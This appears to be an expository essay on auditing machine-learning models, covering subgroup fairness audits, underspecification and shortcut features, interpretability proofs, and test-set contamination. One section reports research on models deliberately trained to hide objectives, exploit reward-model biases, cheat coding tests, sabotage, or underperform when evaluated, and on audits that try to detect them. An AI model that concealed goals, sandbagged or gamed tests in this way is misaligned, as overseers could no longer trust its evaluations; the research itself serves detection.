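Suppose a classifier decides which patients to call back for a second scan. To estimate how often it calls back women over 60, the hospital can run it on scans of 2,400 such women. The share called back will be within two percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, however complicated the classifier is. The hospital doesn't need diagnoses for this estimate, but it does need them to check the group's false positive rate, which is the share of healthy patients called back. To estimate that rate with the same precision, it needs scans of 2,400 women over 60 whom doctors have found to be healthy.

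Checking one attribute at a time can miss a mistreated subgroup. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which the four combinations of race and sex are equally common and a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. The table shows its acceptance rates.

| | Men | Women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, illustrate the same pattern with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company over a seniority system that harmed Black women hired after 1970. The court did not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, and the judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

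Kearns and colleagues measure how differently a classifier treats a group g as follows:

unfairness(g) = Pr[g] × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate|.

This is 0 for women and 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 for Black women. The measure includes the group's size because a sample contains too few members of a tiny group to estimate their acceptance rate. The groups must also come from a limited class, because otherwise every imperfect classifier would be unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. A second version of the measure compares false positive rates and weights each group by its share of healthy patients in the whole population.

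Weighting unfairness by subgroup size can hide a serious fault. In the earlier example where the scanner's mark and the disease nearly always occur together, a classifier that uses only the mark classifies every healthy patient with the mark as ill. These patients make up only about 0.25% of the population, so their weighted unfairness is about 0.0025, and an audit that looks for unfairness above 0.01 would miss them. A hospital that already suspects that the classifier relies on the mark could collect 20 marked scans of healthy patients and find that it gets all of them wrong.

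### Searching all the groups

With 40 yes/no attributes, a conjunction can require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. That makes 3⁴⁰ groups, or about 12 billion billion. Checking them all is limited more by computing time than by data. A computer that checked a million groups per second would need about 385,000 years. About 18,400 people are enough to estimate, to within one percentage point, the share of the population that belongs to one named group and gets accepted. By a counting bound, about 240,000 people are enough to do this for all the groups at once.

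A learning algorithm may be able to avoid checking every group, because if a classifier treats a group differently, membership of the group helps to predict its decisions. Suppose the classifier accepts exactly half of all people and favours group g. The rule "accept the members of g and reject everyone else" then satisfies

Pr[the rule matches the classifier's decision] = 1/2 + 2 × unfairness(g).

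If the classifier disfavours g, the same formula holds for the rule that accepts everyone outside g. In the example, "accept everyone except Black women" matches the classifier's decisions for everyone but white men. That is 75% of people, or 1/2 + 2 × 0.125. A rule based on race alone or sex alone matches its decisions for only 50%.

Finding such a rule is called *weak agnostic learning*. If some function in a class predicts the labels better than a coin toss by a certain margin, a weak learner must find a function in the class that also beats a coin toss, possibly by a smaller margin.

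An auditor can use a weak learner to find a mistreated group. The auditor runs the classifier on a sample of people and gives the learner their protected attributes, such as race and sex, with the classifier's decisions as labels. If some group has an unfairness of 0.05, a rule based on it correctly predicts 60% of the decisions. A learner that finds a rule with at least 58% accuracy has found a group with an unfairness of at least 0.04. For classes such as conjunctions, the auditor runs the learner a second time with the labels reversed, because the complement of a conjunction is usually not a conjunction.

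An auditor can also serve as a weak learner. Suppose half the examples in a set have the label 1, and some rule in the class predicts the labels with 60% accuracy. The learner gives the examples to the auditor as if the labels were a classifier's decisions. The rule describes a group with an unfairness of 0.05. If the auditor finds a group with an unfairness of at least 0.04, that group or its complement predicts the labels with at least 58% accuracy. The labels can be arbitrary, because a real classifier may also use attributes the auditor doesn't see, such as consumer data a credit company has bought.

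Neither conversion changes the distribution of people's attributes, so auditing and weak learning are equally hard on each distribution, apart from small losses in the margins. The theorem assumes that the auditor sees only decisions about randomly drawn people, so it doesn't cover an auditor who also runs the classifier on invented people.

### Hardness and heuristics

Agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case even for conjunctions and halfspaces, so auditing is too. Under standard assumptions, there are distributions for which no polynomial-time algorithm can audit either class.

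The equivalence also means that auditors can use learning methods that work well in practice but lack guarantees, such as logistic regression or boosting. If one of them predicts a classifier's decisions from protected attributes, it has found a group that the classifier treats differently. Because the method specifies who is in the group, the auditor can then confirm this by measuring the difference on fresh data. If the method finds nothing, either there is no such group or the method missed it.

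Kearns and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 1,994 US communities with 122 attributes each, predicting whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. They treated 18 attributes, mostly related to race, as protected, and considered every group that a linear rule on these attributes can describe. Their software, GerryFair, repeatedly looks for the group whose false positive rate differs most from the average, weighted by the group's size, then refits the classifier with a penalty for that difference. Most runs had roughly settled after 6,000 rounds.

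Always predicting low crime gives an error of 30%. The trained classifiers ranged from an error of about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no unfairness. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean that a group whose low-crime communities make up a quarter of the dataset has a false positive rate ten percentage points above or below the average. The team measured both error and unfairness on the training data.

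"None" here means the search found no unfair group. The search used linear regression, which can miss even severe unfairness. In the example with race and sex, neither attribute alone is correlated with the decisions, so a regression gives each a coefficient of zero and doesn't reveal that the classifier rejects every Black woman.

More thorough searches find groups that GerryFair misses. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) looks for the group whose share of the accepted people differs most from its share of the rejected people. That group is the best distinguisher between the two populations, and a learner can search for it at any acceptance rate by giving the accepted and the rejected equal total weight. In the example, Black women are half of the rejected people and none of the accepted, a difference of 0.5. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*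 (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) proves that this difference equals the unfairness divided by the product of the acceptance and rejection rates, here 0.125/0.25, so the same group is worst by both measures.

Němeček and colleagues ran an exact optimization program on five sets of US Census data to look for unfairness in the recorded outcomes themselves. For conjunctions, the program proved that it had found the group with the most unfairness. But the largest dataset had only about 56 million such groups, which a computer could check one by one, so this result doesn't show that the program would work with 40 attributes. For linear groups, the program sometimes reached its limit of 10,000 seconds without finding the best answer, but it consistently found groups with notably more unfairness than those GerryFair found. They conclude that GerryFair may certify a classifier as fair when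 it is not.

The same program can also train fair classifiers by adding a constraint for each unfair group it finds. This never took more than 47 constraints. On new data, unfairness was slightly above the permitted limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times that limit.

Hsu and colleagues warn that when such a program finds no mistreated group, this does not prove the classifier is fair. Optimization programs are fast partly because they use complex shortcuts and approximate arithmetic, which can make them wrongly report that no solution exists. Errors matter less when the program does find a group, because the auditor can check that group directly.

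### Halfspace groups in a Gaussian population

Auditing might still be easy for well-behaved populations. Hsu and colleagues consider people described by n Gaussian measurements and groups that are halfspaces. Weak learning is not enough here. *Boosting*, the usual way to strengthen a weak learner, combines many weak predictors, but it typically reweights the examples, so they may no longer be Gaussian.

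Among groups of one fixed size, unfairness depends only on how often the group's rule matches the classifier. A learner that finds nearly the best rule for that size therefore finds nearly the most favoured group, and reversing the decisions gives the most disfavoured one. The auditor repeats this for a series of sizes.

Halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the distribution each contain exactly half of the population, so an auditor needs to consider only one group size. An existing learning algorithm then gives an auditor that finds a group whose acceptance gap is within 2ε of the largest. This auditor runs in time n^poly(1/ε), which is polynomial in n for any fixed ε.

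Hsu and colleagues also prove that, under a cryptographic assumption called *learning with errors*, no polynomial-time auditor for halfspaces in general can guarantee finding a group with even 1/poly(n) of the worst group's unfairness. Just deciding whether an unfair group exists is also hard.

The proof uses a classifier that divides the space into thin parallel stripes perpendicular to a secret direction and accepts people in every other stripe, with a little noise. Under the assumption, no fast algorithm can tell these decisions from coin tosses. But two halfspaces facing each other can cover the whole space and overlap only inside one accepting stripe. The people in the overlap belong to both halfspaces, and the classifier accepts nearly all of them. Counting them twice pushes the acceptance rate of at least one halfspace above the average of 50%.

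*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extended the result to halfspaces through the centre. A Gaussian population thins out away from the centre, so on the side where the first stripe accepts, each accepting stripe contains slightly more people than the rejecting stripe just beyond it. If the stripes are 0.05 standard deviations wide and there is almost no noise, the classifier accepts about 51% of people on that side and 49% on the other. The method of Hsu and colleagues still works for a fixed ε, but no polynomial-time auditor's error can shrink substantially faster than 1/√(log n).

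An audit that finds no mistreated subgroup is evidence of fairness only if the attributes are close enough to Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking this with the tests developed for testable learning. But the moment test described earlier rejects any data with a yes/no attribute, and Němeček and colleagues note that most protected attributes are discrete.

### Telling decisions from coin tosses

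The equivalence between learning and refutation suggests that auditing isn't much easier when the auditor only has to say whether a mistreated group exists, without naming it. Refutation is the task of telling labels correlated with some function in a class from labels set by coin tosses. In *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, Kothari and Livni (2017) proved that a class has an efficient agnostic learner for a given distribution exactly when it has an efficient refutation algorithm for that distribution.

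It is easy to turn a learning algorithm into a refutation algorithm. The refutation algorithm learns a function from half of the examples and tests it on the other half. If the labels are coin tosses, the function will be right only about half the time.

For the other direction, suppose a refutation algorithm uses 100 examples. It outputs "structure" with probability at least 2/3 if the labels are real and correlated with the class, and at most 1/3 if they are coin tosses. If we replace the real labels with coin tosses one at a time, the probability of "structure" falls by at least 1/3 over the 100 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 1/300 or more.

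This gives a way to predict the label of a new input:

1. Put the new input at the position of that replacement, with coin-toss labels on the examples before it and real labels on those after it.
2. Give the new input a coin-toss label and run the refutation algorithm.
3. If the answer is "structure", predict that label. Otherwise, predict the opposite one.

The prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/300, or about 50.3%. The learner doesn't know which position to use, so it tries them all and compares their accuracy on fresh examples. It then improves the predictor with a form of boosting that changes only the labels, not the distribution of inputs. The conversion is efficient in theory but needs many examples in practice. If refutation takes m examples, learning takes on the order of m³/ε², or about 100 million for m = 100 and ε = 0.1.

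A yes/no auditor can serve as a refutation algorithm, because decisions made by coin toss treat every group alike. A fast auditor would therefore give a fast learner that finds a group the classifier treats differently. The learner is improper, though, so its rule for that group may be too complicated to interpret.

Salil Vadhan independently proved a similar equivalence for realizable, distribution-free learning. Li, Ren and Zhong (2026) extended it to the agnostic case in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*.

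Kothari and Livni point out that refutation is less demanding than property testing. A tester must reject even labels that match some function in the class fairly well but not closely enough, whereas a refutation algorithm may give either answer for labels only weakly correlated with the class. Testing can therefore be harder than improper learning for some classes, even though refutation never is.

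## Models with equal held-out scores that rely on different features

If a classifier mistreats a subgroup, the evidence is in its decisions, and an auditor with enough data and computing time can find it. But if the intended feature and a shortcut lead to the same answers on all the available data, those data contain no evidence about which one the model uses.

### Features that rarely disagree

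Suppose one model uses only the state of the lung, another uses only the scanner's mark, and they give different answers on 0.1% of scans. The probability that a held-out set of 1,000 scans contains none of those scans is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it contains none, the two models get the same score, whatever the correct labels are.

A larger set will contain some scans on which the models disagree, but these barely change the score. Suppose the lung-based model errs on 5.0% of scans and the mark-based model on 5.1%. Telling these rates apart reliably takes about half a million labelled scans. A hospital with only one of the models would also have to know in advance that 5.0% is the error rate of a lung-based model. Examining the disagreements is much easier, but somebody first has to suspect the mark and find scans on which it is misleading.

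If the two models never disagree on the distribution, they get the same score on every held-out set, however large. More computing time doesn't help either, because even someone who knew the whole distribution and the score couldn't tell which features a model relies on. Statisticians say that these features are not *identifiable* from such data.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the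 second predicts 4.5%.

### Training runs that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. To find out how common this is, they trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the network's initial weights. They compared the resulting models on *stress tests*, which use inputs unlike the training data.

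One experiment trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single pretrained network. The table gives each model's average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
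| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |

The copies of ResNet-50 have almost the same accuracy on ordinary images. On pixelated images, the standard deviation of their accuracy is more than 20 times larger, so the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about ten percentage points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images is at most weakly correlated with its accuracy on the altered ones.

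A second experiment measured how much models relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences that contain enough information to settle the answer, but in which a model might instead guess from the usual gender of people in a profession. For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between its gender associations and the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignored the stereotypes would have a correlation near zero. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, a slightly wider range than the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier researchers had found among models of quite different types. More accurate models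 did not rely noticeably more or less on the stereotypes.

So some of these models used the stereotype more than the training data required. In other cases, a shortcut improves the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The surgeons may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the best-scoring model has to use the ink. Choosing the highest-scoring model then selects for the shortcut.

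### The same task with one attention head or five

These experiments used models from 2020, but later work has found similar variation inside language models. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. In each run, it looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the components that move information between words) that carries the answer to a simple task. A set passed if replacing its outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer made the model give that other answer more than 90% of the time. One run needed a single head and another five, though their accuracies were 99% and 97%.

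Differences in outputs between models trained from different random seeds seem to shrink as the models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of such models. These became similar early in training and then diverged. Late in training, they converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. Common words converged more reliably than rare ones. However, similar outputs don't imply similar mechanisms. The evidence also comes mainly from small models, because training a large one repeatedly is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), assembled for such comparisons, contains 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, the largest having 410 million parameters.

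### What pooled data leave open

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no training method can, in general, avoid shortcuts by automatically finding the right feature from labelled examples alone, even if the examples come from several sources. They call a feature *invariant* if it is a direct cause of the label and *spurious* otherwise. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every source, or *environment*, whereas a spurious feature's relation to the label may change.

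Their example uses images of a handwritten 0 or 1 in red or green. In the first dataset, the digit's shape determines the label, apart from some random errors, while in the second the label depends on the digit's colour. Each dataset combines two batches of equal size, and the table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| | Shape matches | Colour matches |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset, batch 1 | 75% | 80% |
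| First dataset, batch 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Second dataset, batch 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Second dataset, batch 2 | 70% | 85% |

If nobody records which batch an image came from, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time in both datasets. Each combination of shape, colour and label also has the same frequency in both datasets. For example, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85, or 63.75%, of images. A method that uses only these frequencies must choose the same feature for both datasets, so it will be wrong for at least one.

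Lin and colleagues confirmed this by testing models on new images in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Models trained the ordinary way scored 14.5% on the first dataset and 80.1% on the second, because they relied mainly on colour in both. A method that tries to infer the batches from the data scored 67.2% and 17.8%. A third method, which received the batch labels, scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

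The general theorem states that for any such pooled distribution, a different choice of invariant features could have produced exactly the same data. Additional information can remove this ambiguity. It might be the time or place at which each example was recorded, which can be used to sort the examples into groups. The method that Lin and colleagues propose finds the invariant features if the groups satisfy two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

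- Once the invariant features are known, membership of any group gives no further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, there is some way of grouping the examples in which its relation to the label differs between groups.

They also prove that their method fails if either condition is false. The first condition rules out making the groups from the labels, because group membership would then reveal the label. The second means that data from several hospitals won't expose the scanner's mark if the mark predicts the disease equally well at all of them.

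Partial information can still help. In a dataset of celebrity photographs where smiling is correlated with gender, ordinary training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. A new method that also received seven other attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender, reached 67.3%. A method that received gender reached 75.0%. Assumptions about the data can also replace extra information. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a minimal set of assumptions for graph data, though a checker would need some reason to believe them.

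Hospital staff can also use common sense to tell, without a statistical method, that the scanner's mark does not cause lung disease. They still need to know whether the finished model uses the mark, and they can experiment on the model to find out.

### Changing the inputs

The resampling test does this by replacing everything outside the intended part of the input and counting how often the model's answer changes. It works even if the two features never disagree on real scans, because the checker can create scans where they do.

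D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using hospital records from 703,782 patients. They used three network designs with five seeds each, and all 15 versions had similar held-out scores. Doctors order extra blood tests, often at unusual hours, for patients they are worried about, so the timing of a test may predict the illness without measuring the kidneys. The team then tested the models after shifting the times in each patient's record and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

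All the versions did worse on the altered records, and their scores varied more. Two versions that differed only in random seed changed different numbers of decisions, mostly about different patients. In a preliminary test, a version trained without any times of day had the same held-out score as the original, so the model didn't need this information to reach that score. The intervention is imperfect because kidney function itself varies a little over the day.

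This approach requires somebody to name the suspected feature. Explanation tools, which rank inputs by importance, are supposed to remove that requirement. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) tested several of these tools on models that compute logical formulas, for which the correct ranking is known. On formulas in which making a variable true can change the result in either direction, the paper's own tool picked out the most important inputs with 34% to 78% accuracy, depending on the test. Shapley values, a widely used method, scored between 15% and 40%, and a common approximation to them never exceeded 4%. An auditor can use such rankings as suggestions for what to intervene on, but if a shortcut isn't near the top of the list, that is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

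### Collecting cases on which the features disagree

A checker who can't alter the inputs convincingly can look for natural examples that separate the two features. When language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, a known shortcut is to answer yes whenever the sentences share most of their words. The HANS test set includes pairs for which yes is the wrong answer. For instance, "the nurse was thanked by the patient" doesn't imply "the nurse thanked the patient".

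D'Amour and colleagues ran HANS on 100 versions of BERT whose accuracy on ordinary pairs lay between 83.4% and 84.4%. The ordinary score barely predicted which versions would do well on HANS, with a rank correlation of 0.07. They also ran stress tests for other weaknesses, such as errors caused by misspellings or negation, and the correlations with HANS results were all between −0.1 and 0.2. Passing one stress test was therefore little evidence of passing another, so a checker needs a separate set of examples for each shortcut that matters.

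Comparing the answers of retrained copies of a model can reveal underspecification without labels and without anyone naming a feature. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images and on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Some of this increase reflects lower accuracy on the unusual photographs, because two copies that are both wrong can give different wrong answers. Agreement between copies would be less informative, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

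### Inspecting the network's internals

He and colleagues calculated how many experiments on a network are needed to establish a claim about its mechanism. Their central quantity, D*, is the average evidence per trial that separates the real mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false, assuming the experimenter divides the trials in the best way. If a procedure may wrongly confirm a false claim with probability at most α, and is sure to confirm the true one eventually, it needs on average at least

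log(1/α)/D* trials.

If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough to tell two models apart. In the team's example, two small networks have identical output probabilities two steps after each input, but signals circulate among the units in one network and only move forward in the other. Experiments that record just these inputs and outputs have D* = 0. Recording one internal unit gives 20-to-1 odds in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

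For many purposes, an internal difference between two networks that always give the same answers doesn't matter. They depend on the same inputs, so if one doesn't use the scanner's mark, the other doesn't either. But experiments on a network's internals might help with features that no set of pixels can separate, such as the shape of a tumour and the brightness of the lung.

The number of trials needed depends on how close the claim is to being false. If the claim is that a set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, certifying a set that succeeds 90.5% of the time takes far more trials than certifying one that succeeds 99% of the time. Simply testing every candidate set on 100 prompts and reporting the result would confirm false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time. With their own procedure, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with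 up to 7.6 billion parameters, usually within the range of trials they had predicted. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) goes further, giving algorithms that prove a circuit agrees with the whole model throughout a continuous region of inputs.

A certified circuit shows where the network carries an answer, but it doesn't by itself show what the circuit responds to. If the chosen heads carry the answer "diseased", the researcher still has to find out whether they detect a tumour or a mark.

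### Blind audits of models with hidden objectives

To test whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have one in 2025. Companies train such models partly with a *reward model*, which scores their answers. The language model learned to exploit known biases in these scores, and further training taught it not to reveal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

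Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later researchers used AI agents. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second process combined the findings of many runs. Anthropic found that both the data search and the inspection tools were key to success. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

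AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

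The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool uses a second language model to write the beginnings of many texts, which the audited model then continues outside its usual chat format. On the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained less strongly not to confess it, the agent found the behaviour 86.6% of the time with this tool. It probably succeeded there for the same reason the human teams did, since the continuations can reproduce parts of the training documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

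Inspecting internals helped somewhat on the easiest group of models but reduced the agents' success on models with the stronger training. In one case, the tool correctly pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on such problems by writing the expected test results into its code, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed it.

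Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. Agents with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, six percentage points more than with the next-best tool at the time, but only one point more than with the best tool in the revised version of AuditBench. On a replica of the model that Marks and colleagues built, the tool revealed 16 of 52 trained behaviours, compared with two for the model alone, but never the objective behind them. *WaXup* (2026) improves the training of such tools by averaging the weights of several example models to create new examples.

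These success rates affect how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 4.5%. At the 22.2% rate for the hardest group, it lowers the probability only to 8%. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden objective would resemble. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour for the agent to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

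In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent examined five models, found all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had received no training to hide what they were doing.

### Proving performance from a mechanism

Understanding how a network works could also replace some testing. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this understanding to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, with different seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

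The networks all use a similar method. A single attention head gives about 3.4 times more weight to a number than to the number just below it, so it concentrates on the largest one and copies it to the output. The table compares three kinds of proof, and its second column gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations, used as a measure of the proof's length.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
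|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network but has to cover all 16.8 million possible inputs. The second only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers, because the order of the numbers hardly matters and the attention and copying steps can be checked separately. The third also replaces some of the network's calculations with simpler approximations.

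Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation never describes the network perfectly, and a proof must allow for the largest error that the omitted parts could cause. For example, if 100 components each contribute an unexplained error of 0.1 in a random direction, the total will usually be around 1, but without information about the directions, a proof must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

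*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the trade-off also provides a way to judge explanations. A better explanation should give a stronger guarantee for the same length of proof. If an explanation leads to a short proof of high accuracy, it must describe something important about how the network works. The method is one of the few that connect a model's score to its mechanism. But like other methods based on formal proof, it requires an exact definition of the correct answer for every input, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for reading a chest scan.

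### Whether good behaviour is enough

A developer might reply that there is no need to investigate which features a model uses, because patients are no worse off if it looks at a mark but gives good answers everywhere it will be used. This is correct if the mark and the disease agree on every scan the model will ever see. This is also why a fresh test at each new hospital is often a better use of money than investigating the model's features.

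The hard part is establishing how a model will behave on kinds of data it hasn't been tested on. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a formula that predicts eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different selection from groups of genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The versions did about equally well on British test data but varied widely on people from other backgrounds, and the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated (0.135). A developer with data from those other people could have picked a good version without knowing which variants cause high eye pressure. That knowledge would have been necessary without the data, because causal variants are more likely than the variants that occur with them to keep predicting eye pressure in a new population.

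The same applies to changes over time. A hospital cannot collect scans today from a machine that its supplier will introduce next year. If the hospital knows its model ignores everything outside the lungs, it can at least rule out a failure caused by a new mark in the corner of the image.

The reply is weakest for a model that can detect when it is being tested. The shortcut feature is then the fact that the model is being tested, which is true of every example in every test set. The UK AI Security Institute trained models to perform badly on purpose when evaluators measured their abilities. According to Shenoy and colleagues, ten detection methods failed to identify these models reliably. The introspection tool did somewhat better, reporting deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't underperform on purpose. Good behaviour on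 a test is evidence about such a model only if the test looks exactly like real use. The developer could instead monitor the model in real use, but would then discover failures only after they happened.

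## Test sets that leaked into training or were used many times

A test that looks exactly like real use can still mislead if the model has already seen the answers. Every estimate of error from a held-out set assumes that its examples did not influence the model. Developers of large language models can rarely guarantee this, because they train on much of the public internet, where people post tests and their solutions. Even a secret test set becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting their models in response to the scores.

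### Evaluating a model on examples it may have memorized

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can do without assuming that the examples are new to the model. The evaluator must estimate the model's error on a whole distribution, using n labelled examples drawn at random from it and the model's output on each. The developer has the same examples and may use them in any way to build any model.

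Talwar proves that this is possible only if a small number of inputs make up most of the distribution, a property called *amenability*. Let a_k be the probability that a random input is not among the k most common ones. The distribution is amenable if a_k approaches zero as k grows, and the faster it does, the fewer examples the evaluator needs. A Gaussian is not amenable, because every individual input has probability zero and a_k is therefore 1 for every k.

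Talwar gives the example of a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Suppose that 50 questions, such as "How much is a monthly pass?", make up 98% of what riders ask. Even if the chatbot memorized the answers from the internet, they are just as useful to riders, so its score on these questions is a good guide to its performance. The rarer questions can change its overall error by at most two percentage points. Removing the leaked questions would make the test worse, because it would then cover only 2% of what riders ask.

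The evaluator uses one part of the examples to record the model's output on each distinct input, and the other part to estimate how common each input is. Any input that appears only in the second part counts as an error. For yes/no labels, Talwar proves that

n = k ln(k/δ)/α + 2(k ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/α²

examples are enough to estimate the error to within 3α + a_k, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The first term ensures that the evaluator sees nearly all the common inputs, and the second that it measures their frequencies accurately. For k = 50, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.025, this is about 820,000 examples, for an estimate within three percentage points plus a_k. About 2,000 fresh examples would give an estimate within three points for any distribution.

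The number grows with k because a developer who has seen the examples can exploit chance variation in them. Suppose the 50 questions are equally common, though the evaluator doesn't know this. Among 5,000 examples, each question appears about 100 times, give or take 10. The developer could build a chatbot that answers only the 25 most frequent questions in the examples correctly. Its true error is 50%, but its error on the examples is about 46%. For a chatbot built without seeing the examples, the two errors would usually differ by less than one point. Reducing the developer's advantage to one point takes about 80,000 examples. Talwar proves that no method can avoid this kind of dependence on k.

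### When nearly every input is new

No two chest scans are exactly alike, so their distribution is far from amenable. Suppose a public benchmark contains 10,000 labelled scans. One model diagnoses every scan correctly. Another has stored the 10,000 scans with their labels and misdiagnoses all scans outside the benchmark. The two models give identical outputs on the benchmark, so the evaluator must give both the same error estimate, although one has an error of 0% and the other almost 100%.

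The same argument works for any distribution. If k examples let an evaluator estimate every model's error to within e on average, then some set of at most k inputs has a total probability of at least 1 − 2e. For 10,000 scans to give an estimate within five percentage points on average, a set of at most 10,000 distinct scans would have to make up at least 90% of all the scans a hospital ever sees. Restricting the correct rule to a simple class doesn't help the evaluator, because the developer can still build both models.

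Few developers would deliberately build the second model, and Talwar describes the developer in this proof as very adversarial. It is an open question whether evaluation would be possible for more distributions if developers were held to some reasonable restriction that an evaluator could verify.

The evaluator doesn't have to assume that a distribution is amenable. No finite sample can confirm that inputs are Gaussian, but a sample can show how much of the distribution the most common inputs make up. Talwar uses this share to calculate upper and lower limits on the model's error that are valid for any distribution. The limits are close together if a few inputs make up most of the distribution, but too far apart to be useful for scans that never repeat.

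Some real data are close to amenable. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 1,000 distinct words account for nearly three quarters of the total, 10,000 for nearly 93% and 100,000 for nearly 99%. Talwar suggests that an evaluator could therefore test an English text-to-speech system on a moderate number of words. Whole sentences repeat much less often, but an evaluator could group similar inputs. For example, more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks. Grouping works only if a model does about equally well on every input in a group, and it may not if it has memorized some of the answers.

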